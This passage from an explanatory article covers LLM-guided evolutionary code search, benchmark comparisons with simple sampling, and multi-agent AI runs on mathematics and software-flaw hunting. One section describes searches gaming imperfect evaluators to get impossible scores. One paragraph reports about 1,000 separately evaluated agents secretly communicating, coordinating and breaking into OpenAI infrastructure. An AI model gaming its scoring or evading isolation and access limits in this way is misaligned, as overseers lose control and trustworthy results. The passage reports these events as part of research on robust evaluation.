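Researchers continued to use the approach in 2026. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), a system based on an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve improved bounds on how many 1s a table of 0s and 1s can contain without certain patterns. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) studies how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows as they become very large. AlphaEvolve rewrote the program that optimises the bound. Each evaluation took about five hours on one graphics processor, far beyond FunSearch's limit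 of about 20 minutes. The best results came when each new program started from the best solution its parent had found.

The gains are not universal. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for ways of counting certain structures, but an earlier paper had better bounds for one of the two families it studied. The programs also ran out of computing power at larger sizes, which made the lower bounds misleadingly suggest that the counts fall.

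### When programs exploit the evaluator

An evolutionary system increases the score its evaluator returns, whether or not that score measures what the user wants. Georgiev and colleagues saw this happen on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap over all shifts from 0 to 1, divided by the square of the function's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411.

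The evaluator estimated the overlaps by numerical integration, which calculates an area from a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually produced one so irregular that the estimate was badly wrong and the score impossibly high.

As a simplified example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A curve that is zero almost everywhere, with a very thin spike of height 1 at each of those points, would appear to have an area of 1, although its true area is close to zero. A sensible person wouldn't propose this curve, but a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest-scoring ones may well find it.

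Evolution makes such a gap more dangerous than independent sampling does. Iyengar's formula for imperfect evaluators assumes that a fixed share of wrong answers passes. In an evolving population, a wrong answer with a high score goes into later prompts, and the model writes more programs like it, so the share of false successes can grow during the run. A proved limit such as 0.411 makes the problem easy to notice, but on many open problems a false record would look just like a real one.

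To fix this, the researchers allowed only step functions in later problems. These are constant over intervals of a fixed width, so a program could no longer produce thin spikes that fell between the evaluator's points. With this restriction and search mode, AlphaEvolve improved the earlier bounds on the other autocorrelation problems.

Other gaps came from checking a condition such as "always positive" at only some points, or from relying on a cheap language model inside the evaluator. A score can also reward a valid but uninteresting answer. In one search for a counterexample to a conjecture, constant functions came as close as possible to violating the conjecture without doing so, so the researchers had to add a penalty for anything nearly constant.

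*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) recommends keeping the scoring code entirely separate from the code that AlphaEvolve can change. This prevents a program from rewriting its own test, though it doesn't help if the test has a gap.

A strict evaluator is often too slow to run on every candidate. For the uncertainty principle, Georgiev and colleagues used a fast evaluator with rounded arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions. The work on the matrix multiplication exponent applies the strict check to the final solution. It converts the solution to fractions, recalculates every quantity exactly, and rounds each logarithm in the direction that makes the conditions harder to satisfy. A result that depended on a rounding error would fail.

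## Testing whether evolution beats simpler sampling

A system that generates thousands of programs, scores them all and keeps the best will often find something good, even if it generates each program without feedback from earlier ones. AlphaEvolve's records alone therefore don't show that evolving a population of programs helped. To test that, researchers have to compare evolution with independent sampling.

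### What feedback can add and how to test it

Feedback helps most when a good program needs several improvements, each building on the one before. Suppose it needs three, and the model makes any one of them in 1 of 20 attempts. An independent attempt has to make all three at once, which happens about once in 8,000 tries. A system that keeps each improvement needs about 20 attempts per improvement, or 60 in total. If the program needs only one improvement, both approaches take about 20 attempts, so evolution has no advantage.

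A fair test gives evolution and simpler sampling the same model, prompt, starting program, evaluator and budget, so that they differ only in feedback. It also repeats each run, because luck can easily decide a single one. In *Evolution or Illusion*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 programs per run. On Cloudcast, a task of sending data to many cloud locations as cheaply as possible, the system EvoX ranked last on the average of single runs but first on the best of 40. Published comparisons usually use one run, or at most three.

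### What AlphaEvolve lost without each part

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's components on two tasks, faster matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many spheres can touch a central one). It ran each version three times and averaged the results over all cases.

| Part removed | What the system did instead | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both |
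| Context in the prompt | Left out the background on the problem | Both |
| Evolved prompts | Stopped the models from improving their own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Whole-file evolution | Let the model change only the loss function, which measures how far a candidate is from a valid method | Matrix multiplication |
| Mixture of models | Used one small model | Matrix multiplication |

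Every removal made the results worse, and Google DeepMind calls each loss significant. Its plots show a combined score against the share of the compute budget used, so readers can't tell how many extra multiplications or missing spheres each removal caused.

Only the version without evolution tests the effect of the population itself, because background material, a stronger model and permission to change the whole file would probably help independent sampling too. The result without evolution is believable for matrix multiplication, where the winning program came from 15 successive changes. A model that always starts from the original program would have to make the equivalent of all 15 in one reply.

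In FunSearch's ablation, which used a much older model, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for a symmetric admissible set with 3,003 members. They ran each version of the system five times, generating about 2.5 million programs per run. The full system completed the set in two runs. A version that showed the model one earlier program instead of two succeeded once, and the versions without evolution, without islands or without the skeleton never succeeded. These counts are weak evidence, since a system that succeeds 40% of the time will fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. The average size of the sets is more informative, and it fell sharply without evolution. A version that replaced the language model with random changes to the code stalled at least 240 members short, even after 50 million programs.

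*CodeEvolve* also tested plain evolution, without the paper's additions. When packing 26 circles into a square, plain evolution needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. With 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

### The 2024 comparison

Developers ran all of these ablations on their own systems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early outside comparison in *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design*. They tested FunSearch and two other evolutionary methods, EoH and ReEvo, on four problems: an admissible set, two collections of online bin-packing problems, and the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of places). Each run could evaluate 10,000 programs, and they repeated every experiment five times.

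A deliberately simple baseline shows the model the best program so far, asks for a new one, and keeps the new one only if it scores better. This baseline was competitive with the more elaborate methods on every problem except one of the bin-packing collections. EoH was consistently best on the travelling salesman problem, but no method was best on every problem.

Sampling without feedback did badly. GPT-3.5 was still well short of the best known results after 100,000 queries, while the simple loop did better on average with 500. The researchers judged sampling by a small top fraction of its programs, which is somewhat harsh because a user needs only the best one. Stronger models didn't close the gap. For eight of the nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the best program from 10,000 samples was 4.2% to 4.6% worse than the best known result.

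Zhang and colleagues say progress was hard to judge because earlier studies tested different methods with different starting programs, stopping rules and models. Those studies also compared the methods mostly with random search or simple hand-written rules. The new results support using feedback, but give much less support to complicated ways of managing it.

### Simple baselines at the same price

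Two years later, with much better models, even independent sampling did well. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* compared two baselines with purpose-built systems. In the sequential baseline, the model writes 20 programs, sees three picked at random from those that ran, along with their results, and writes another 20. After ten rounds, the process starts over from scratch. The model gets feedback, but programs with higher scores are no more likely to be picked.

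The main comparison was with an open-source system that Lange, Imajuku and Cetin introduced in *ShinkaEvolve* (2025). In the machine-learning competitions, where each method had a day to train a predictive model, the comparison was with AIDE, a system built for that purpose.

| Tasks | Limit for each task | Opponent | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential sampling matched or beat it |
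|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine mathematical bounds from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Ten programming contests in optimisation | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Ten machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The competitions provide the clearest evidence that feedback helps. Programs almost never ran on the first attempt, so the researchers had to add an error-repair step to both baselines. Even then, the sequential baseline did much better than the independent one.

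The mathematical results are less certain, because the budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. For the later version, the researchers tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive at its defaults, which may be why the count fell to four. Comparing a simple baseline with an untuned method can make the baseline look better than it is.

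On one of the nine problems, the kissing number in 11 dimensions, every $20 method fell far short of the 593 spheres AlphaEvolve had found. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both baselines reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. The kissing number problem is also one of the two tasks on which Google DeepMind found that evolution helped, so the two studies don't really contradict each other.

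A fourth test shows how a noisy evaluator can undermine any search. The systems had to design procedures for answering competition mathematics questions with several model calls. The evaluator scored each design on 90 answers, so the design with the highest score was often just the luckiest. The selected designs' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions, compared with about 5% for a hand-written procedure that takes the most common of several answers. This procedure beat all the designs that the searches had first selected. After ten re-evaluations, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

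### How much the problem's formulation contributed

*Simple Baselines* attributes many apparent advantages to what people supply before the search begins. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing suggests where to put large circles and which optimisation routines to try. The system reached its best published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Both baselines, however, did worse with ShinkaEvolve's prompt than with the plain one, perhaps because its developers had written it to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

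How people define the space of possible answers can matter even more. For the uncertainty principle, AlphaEvolve and all the $20 methods lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, using functions built from four terms. The researchers then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With this new formulation, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the original search's. By contrast, limiting circles to a radius of 0.1 led all three methods to the same, worse packing.

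This helps explain why earlier comparisons were misleading. When a paper presents both a new search method and a new discovery, readers can easily assume that the method made the discovery possible. Researchers also often compare their results with published numbers without rerunning the older system on the same prompt and problem formulation.

Setting up the problem can take considerable human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that experts spent many months adjusting goals, constraints and scores before AlphaEvolve gave them valid solutions. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) focuses on this setup, changing how the optimisation problem is presented to the model instead of refining the evolutionary loop.

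With a good formulation, a search may not need a language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) looked for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A conventional genetic algorithm, searching codes of the same general form as the language model's, reached a total capacity of 1,037 in 14,000 evaluations, compared with 704 in 213,000 for the language model. But capacity was only part of the score that the language model search optimized, and the other part was unreliable, so the comparison covers at most half of the task. Random search did worse than both, and taking ten times as many samples improved its result by a factor of only 1.7.

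### Comparing evolution and sampling by tokens

Most of these studies count programs, but an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and so uses more tokens than a fresh request. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured the difference in 600 runs with GPT-5 mini. Evolutionary systems used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per program, while independent sampling used 4,000 to 6,000. At equal numbers of programs, evolution therefore used nearly six times as many tokens as sampling.

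The researchers then compared the best scores each method reached with the same number of tokens, and repeated parts of the experiment with other models. The table gives evolution's lead over independent sampling, from the weakest to the strongest of the three evolutionary systems.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spread points out so that no three form a small triangle) | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
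| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM (schedule requests to language models) | about 0% | 6% to 15% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and system, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash it led by more than 5% in all nine. The benefit evidently depends on the model as well as the task, perhaps because later edits have more to fix when a model's first attempts are weaker.

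With GPT-5 mini, evolution's average lead over independent sampling was 9% at equal numbers of programs and 7% at equal tokens. Checking the winning programs changed the results much more. On transaction scheduling, one system seemed to score five times as high as independent sampling, but its best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. After the researchers excluded such programs, the lead was 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all had this fault, so evolution had spread it through the population.

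The test may also understate evolution. The pool of independent samples covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary runs' tokens. At that point evolution was still improving, but sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the samples added nothing on circle packing and 3.6% on Cloudcast.

A lead of a few percent can also decide whether a method sets a record. The best packing of 26 circles in this series of experiments has radii that add up to about 2.636, so a 4% lead puts independent sampling at roughly 2.53, below the record of 2.634 that stood before AlphaEvolve. The same lead may not justify a complicated system for someone who just needs a decent schedule.

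### Fewer samples, a trained model or a full agent

ShinkaEvolve tries to waste fewer attempts during evolution. It favours parent programs that score well and have few descendants. Of two programs with the same score, one with no descendants is ten times as likely to be chosen as one with nine. Before evaluating a new program, it compares the program with existing ones, and if it finds a close match, it uses a language model to judge whether the new program is meaningfully different. During the run, it increasingly uses whichever of several language models produces the largest improvements. Lange and colleagues report that it beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing within 150 evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

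*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), by contrast, removes nearly all the components of evolutionary search. Its method asks for up to 512 edits of the best program so far, keeps the best result, and repeats. This is essentially the 2024 baseline with many attempts in parallel. With the same number of model replies, the method beat independent sampling on circle packing and tied with it on a problem about sums and differences of sets. On Erdős's overlap problem, it found the best single result, although independent sampling also did well on average.

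A more drastic option is to change the model itself during the search. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model on the one problem it has to solve. The aim is a single exceptional solution, so the model doesn't need to get better at anything else. So far the method needs a continuous score, which rules out tasks graded only as pass or fail.

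TTT-Discover lowered the Erdős bound to 0.380876, compared with AlphaEvolve's 0.380923. Beck and colleagues reached 0.380882 without training, using a model about a sixth of the size, so it is unclear how much training contributed to TTT-Discover's result. They also tried a different form of training and found that it raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score, which is worse for a search that keeps only its best result.

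*AVO* (2026) uses a full coding agent, instead of a single model reply, to produce each new program. AlphaEvolve's model can't test a change before submitting it, according to lecture notes from the University of Virginia. AVO's agent can read documentation, run the code, find out why it is slow, and try again before submitting anything. NVIDIA developed AVO and used it to speed up the attention calculation on its own chips. In seven days, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. The best were up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's cuDNN library and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, both of which experts had spent months optimising.

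One of AVO's changes made the program about 2% faster by moving spare memory to a part that was running short. An agent can find that kind of problem only by measuring the running code. But the speed-up doesn't show that evolution was necessary. AVO is close to one long-running agent with a history of saved versions, so the natural baseline is the same agent working for seven days with ordinary notes.

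### Sample counts on circle packing

Nearly every system in this field has a reported result for packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the goal is to maximize the sum of the radii.

| Method | Model | Programs | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 | Thousands in typical use | 2.63586 |
| ShinkaEvolve, prompt with hints | Several | 150 | 2.63598 |
| Independent sampling, plain prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 2,000 | 2.632 |
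| Sequential sampling, plain prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Up to 1,200 | 2.63590 |
| Hill Sampling | gpt-oss-20b | 7,168 | 2.63598 |
| EvoX, average single run | GPT-5 mini | 200 | 2.6141 |
| EvoX, best of 40 runs | GPT-5 mini | 8,000 | 2.6360 |

ShinkaEvolve needed the fewest programs by far, but that count excludes its extra model calls for judging novelty and summarising progress. Its 150 programs also cost about $12, or 8 cents each, compared with 2.5 to 4 cents each for a cheaper configuration in the *Simple Baselines* study. Hill Sampling used nearly 50 times as many programs, but generated them with a small open model that ran for under five hours on eight graphics processors.

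Expert knowledge can replace much of the search. Once the centres of the circles are fixed, a standard calculation gives the best radii, so the program has to search over 52 numbers instead of 78. When researchers provided a function that does this calculation, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's result with 1,000 samples.

The smallest differences between the records mean very little. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows no overlap between circles, while ShinkaEvolve's allows an overlap of one ten-millionth. That tolerance lets every radius grow by half that amount, which adds about 0.0000013 to the sum of the radii. ShinkaEvolve's reported 2.635983283 exceeds Hill Sampling's 2.635983085, measured without tolerance, by only 0.0000002.

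### When feedback is worth its cost

If an edit uses six times as many tokens as a fresh program, feedback has to cut the number of attempts more than sixfold to save tokens. In the earlier example with three improvements, 60 edits use as many tokens as 360 fresh programs, while independent sampling needs 8,000. With only one improvement, 20 edits use as many tokens as 120 fresh programs, while independent sampling needs only 20.

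Feedback is therefore most useful when partial progress raises the score and good solutions take many steps, as on Heilbronn and matrix multiplication. It also helps when code rarely runs on the first try. Independent sampling is enough when fresh programs score close to the best result anyone has found, as GPT-5 mini's did on PRISM. Independent sampling may also suit a user in a hurry, because no attempt has to wait for another. On the mathematical bounds, the two simple baselines took one to three hours per problem, and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

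To check whether evolution helps on a new problem, a builder can spend a small part of the budget on independent samples and the same number of tokens on a loop that keeps only the best program, running each several times. If the loop does better, the builder still has to choose between a few long runs and many short ones. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, Oved and colleagues got the best results from EvoX with four runs of 196 programs each, but OpenEvolve, another system, did best with 36 runs of 22 programs each. If the simple loop keeps getting stuck, islands, archives and novelty checks are worth trying, and the builder can compare them with the loop in the same way.

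## Letting agents share their findings

Instances in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't need to talk to each other, because a score shows which programs are worth building on. A half-finished proof rarely has a score, so agents working on one together have to explain in words what they have tried, what they think they have shown and where they are stuck. Each agent also has to decide how far to trust the others. OpenAI's agents did this on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

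### The question about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid with a constant density of 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The symbol ∇ stands for rates of change in space. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or blowup. Viscosity tends to prevent blowup by evening out differences in speed.

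The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Under C and D, it can break down, and a smooth outside force may be acting. A proof of A or B has to cover every smooth starting state, but a single example of breakdown is enough to prove C or D.

Rearranging the equation shows why an example is hard to find. Anyone can pick a motion u and calculate the force that would produce it:

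f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

If the speed becomes infinite, terms on the right do too, and normally so does the force. The rules forbid an infinite force. OpenAI's agents found a motion in which the infinite parts cancel and leave a smooth force. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up while its total energy stays finite. This establishes both C and D.

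### From many problems to one

OpenAI set groups of agents to work on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize problems. The groups worked on all the open problems on the list and a few others. The agents ran a new model that OpenAI had been training since August 28, and they could read a stored copy of the internet, run code and send messages within their own group.

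Different groups received different versions of each question. On Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups for A or B and others for C or D, so it didn't have to guess the outcome in advance. Experts might well have guessed wrong. Diego Córdoba, whose work on blowup both AI-assisted teams later drew on, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity.

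The company also included some problems that it expected to be easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (ν = 0), with no outside force (f = 0). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that solutions can blow up. OpenAI had not expected this result, which made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising of the big problems. The company moved agents there from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result into their prompts. The agents switched to a further trained version of the model when it became available.

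OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from every group and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received this guidance. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, an older and weaker model than the one that found it, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

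The separate groups served much the same purpose as the islands in FunSearch, which copied programs between islands based on their scores. OpenAI had no scores, so the transfer depended on Codex identifying useful intermediate results and on people deciding when to ask.

### A tool for sending messages

Within a group, the agents largely organised themselves. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who works on multi-agent systems, objected in an interview to the usual arrangement of an orchestrator and workers because two workers with similar tasks normally can't ask each other for help (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*; published in Chinese in 程, 2026, *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜*). A worker that doesn't understand its brief can only return it with a question or guess what the orchestrator meant. Adding a channel for every such case soon makes the system complicated.

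His team gives agents very little structure. An agent can message another at any time, and the system writes the message into the recipient's context. The agents decide for themselves when to do this. In one exchange that Brown remembers, an agent announced an answer and another replied that it had got a different one. They went through each other's reasoning until they agreed on where the mistake was, and one then told the group it had changed its answer.

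Anthropic's early Research agents only distracted each other with their updates, but models have improved a lot since 2025. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) writes that he had expected groups of agents to need careful human design, as companies do, but now thinks AI can learn to organise work. The Navier–Stokes run only partly supports this view, because the agents managed their own conversations but people chose the problems, moved agents between problems and decided when to combine the groups' findings.

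Agents' readiness to cooperate can also cause problems. 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！* reports Brown's account of an incident in which about 1,000 agents that OpenAI was evaluating separately found an unexpected way to communicate and began to coordinate. They eventually broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Brown suspects that the habit came from training in which other agents had always been partners. A builder who wants independent attempts from such models needs to isolate the agents from one another, because they may find a way to communicate even without a message tool.

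### Tokens, messages and agent-years

On Navier–Stokes, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. OpenAI says the successful group had "on the order of 10,000" agents. That could reasonably mean anywhere from about 3,000 to 30,000, so the averages per agent are uncertain too.

| Agents | Tokens written by each | Messages sent by each | Time one agent would need at the same pace |
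|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 43 million | 900 | 30 years |
| 10,000 | 13 million | 270 | 100 years |
| 30,000 | 4.3 million | 90 | 300 years |

The last column multiplies the number of agents by 88 hours, which assumes they all worked from start to finish. Many joined later, when OpenAI moved them from other problems, so the figures in that column are probably too high. With 10,000 agents, the average pace comes to 41 tokens a second, well below the 100 assumed in the earlier estimate of 41 years. Patel's much-repeated figure of 4,000 years comes from a different comparison, with a person who thinks at a little over four tokens a second for eight hours each working day.

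None of these figures predicts how long a single agent would have taken. It would have duplicated less work, but it might have settled on a bad approach in the first week and never finished.

The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, whatever the size of the group. With 10,000 agents, each sent one message roughly every 20 minutes. They therefore worked alone most of the time and reported occasionally.

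The other ratio concerns reading. Suppose a message averages 300 tokens. Writing all 2.7 million of them takes 810 million tokens, only 0.6% of the total. But if every message went to every agent, each agent would have to read 810 million tokens, about 60 times as many as it wrote. Even if each message went to only ten agents, an average agent would receive 2,700 messages totalling 810,000 tokens, which would fill most of a million-token context window. A group this large therefore can't share a single chat room. Most messages must go to very few agents, or the system has to summarise them on the way.

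Willison calculates that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The new model had no public price, but the estimate is consistent with Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), in which OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

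More than half of the tokens, 170 billion, went to problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI's announcement reports only one solution among those, the Euler result. Some of those tokens were needed to find out which problem could be solved. A builder who plans only for the successful part of such a run will greatly underestimate the tokens it needs.

### How much of the result came from running many agents

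OpenAI has not published any run in which a single agent tried Navier–Stokes, or any in which thousands of agents tried it without communicating. Brown says nobody at the company has done the single-agent experiment. It would give only one data point, and he considers a full ablation at this scale too expensive. His team plans to study groups of 64, 128 and 256 agents instead.

Testing the value of communication would be much cheaper on the Euler problem. A hundred agents working for 50 hours put in 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. If they wrote at the same pace, they produced about 740 million tokens, which would cost around $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. OpenAI could run 100 agents with messages and 100 without, ten times each, for under $1 million. The comparison would also need a model that had never seen the published proof, and finding one is becoming a bigger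 obstacle than the cost.

Brown would give the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit. He says a general and very strong model mattered most, and that multi-agent systems are overpraised because they are new and eye-catching. His opinion deserves some weight, since he works on multi-agent systems and has an incentive to promote them. But the 10% is not a measurement, and credit is hard to divide when a result needs two things at once. A weaker model might not have found the proof with any number of agents, and a single agent running the new model might have taken decades. If both are true, finding the proof by September required both the new model and the parallelism.

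Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, similarly argues that, for such groups in general, adding agents mostly increases speed and does much less to help them solve harder problems.

OpenAI used 100 agents for its Euler result and 10,000 for Navier–Stokes, but the two efforts also differed in other ways. The Navier–Stokes group had the Euler result in its prompts, a better-trained version of the model and a digest of what the other groups had found. Any of these could have mattered more than the extra agents, and OpenAI hasn't tested them separately, so the two results don't show how many agents each problem needs.

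Two experts directing ordinary AI tools reached a major result on the same family of equations without thousands of agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Claude and Codex as assistants to prove that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Scientific American, they had worked on the approach for about a year, with slow progress until August 15. A week later, they had a proof verified in Lean.

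The comparison is far from exact. OpenAI's Euler result is stronger because it has no outside force, so the blowup has to come entirely from the fluid's own motion. Its agents also took two days, while the pair took a year. But the pair had weaker models for most of that year, and contributed expert judgement that OpenAI's agents had to work without. Quanta Magazine reports that the pair also have an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

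Both efforts depended heavily on earlier human work. Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a blowup from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was not smooth enough for the prize. The remaining step was to build a similar sequence with a smooth total force. The agents therefore started with a promising strategy and a fairly well-defined obstacle, a much better position than the problem's 90-year history suggests.

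The timing led to a dispute over credit. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from the pair's work, and whether their private Codex material had played a part. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### Open problems solved from single prompts

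OpenAI's other mathematical results of 2026 show how much its models can do without a large group of them working on one question. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which the company published in August, presents new results on ten open problems, all produced by an early version of Astra. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, or $200 per problem. The Navier–Stokes proof cost tens of thousands of times as much.

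A much larger set followed in October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had produced solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore produced results on about 9% of them, with almost no human guidance.

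These results support Brown's view that the model matters most. They don't show that a single agent could have handled Navier–Stokes, because OpenAI could choose which results to publish. A 9% success rate on 4,000 problems yields hundreds of papers if any of the problems will do, but the same rate usually yields nothing on one particular problem. The October set also involved parallel work, but on separate problems, which required no coordination.

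A model can also respond to a single prompt by launching other agents, so the number of prompts shows how much people intervened but not how many agents ran.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

A better test of sharing compares agents that can communicate with agents that can't on the same kind of work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes close to this with a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects.

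In the coordinated version, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview each had their own virtual machine and the same prompt. They had a common forum where they could divide up the work, share what they learned and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the independent version, Anthropic assigned each agent a section of code, and the agents had no contact.

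| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| The same, counting only core code | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

With the same number of tokens, the group would have found about three times as many flaws as the independent agents. It found almost 13 times as many in total, but it used about four times as many tokens. It found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have had about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, the amount the independent agents used.

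Most of that lead comes from where the agents searched. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core directories of each project, while the group could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside those directories. Flaws may be easier to find there. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core directories, it judged the two methods comparable. The group was still about 50% ahead by the table's rough figures, but the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so chance could account for most or all of the difference.

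The restricted comparison is also flawed, because it leaves out the group's discoveries outside the core directories but still counts the tokens spent making them. If the group spent half its tokens outside those directories, its yield per token within the core code was about twice what the table shows. Anthropic could settle the matter fairly simply by letting independent agents search anywhere, or by confining the group to the core directories, and comparing again.

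Sharing might add little on this task because an agent can find a flaw without knowing about any other, and a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's work. Communication can stop two agents from searching the same file, but so can assigning each agent its own section, which requires no messages. Unlike fixed assignments, a forum can let agents change plans during the run. The agents in the group built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and moved to wherever they expected to find the most. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The experiment shows the benefit of letting agents choose where to look, but can't separate it from the benefit of talking.

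The two methods had only 12 flaws in common. The group therefore missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, even with four times the tokens. This also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. The group found about 133 flaws in the core code, including 12 of the independent agents' 21, or 57%. If those 21 are typical, the core code contains about

133 / 0.57 ≈ 233

flaws, of which some 90 escaped both searches. The real number is probably higher, because the easiest flaws are the ones both methods are likely to find. With so much left to discover, running both methods makes sense, and together they found 275 distinct flaws.

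Changing the model made a large difference here too. A coordinated group running the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview. The two runs may not have used the same number of tokens, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

### Building one game together

Anthropic's second experiment used a task whose parts do depend on each other. Groups of agents had to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent again had its own virtual machine, and the group had a forum and a shared code repository. The groups ranged from 10 to 80 agents, used five different Claude models and worked for 12 hours.

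To change shared code, an agent submits a proposed set of edits called a pull request, which is then merged or left open. If two agents have edited the same lines, their requests conflict and someone has to reconcile them. Anthropic measured what fraction of requests the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. For each agent, the second measure is the share of code in a file that other agents wrote, averaged over files with more weight on those where the agent wrote more.

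Take two files of equal length. An agent that wrote 90% of one and 10% of the other scores

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

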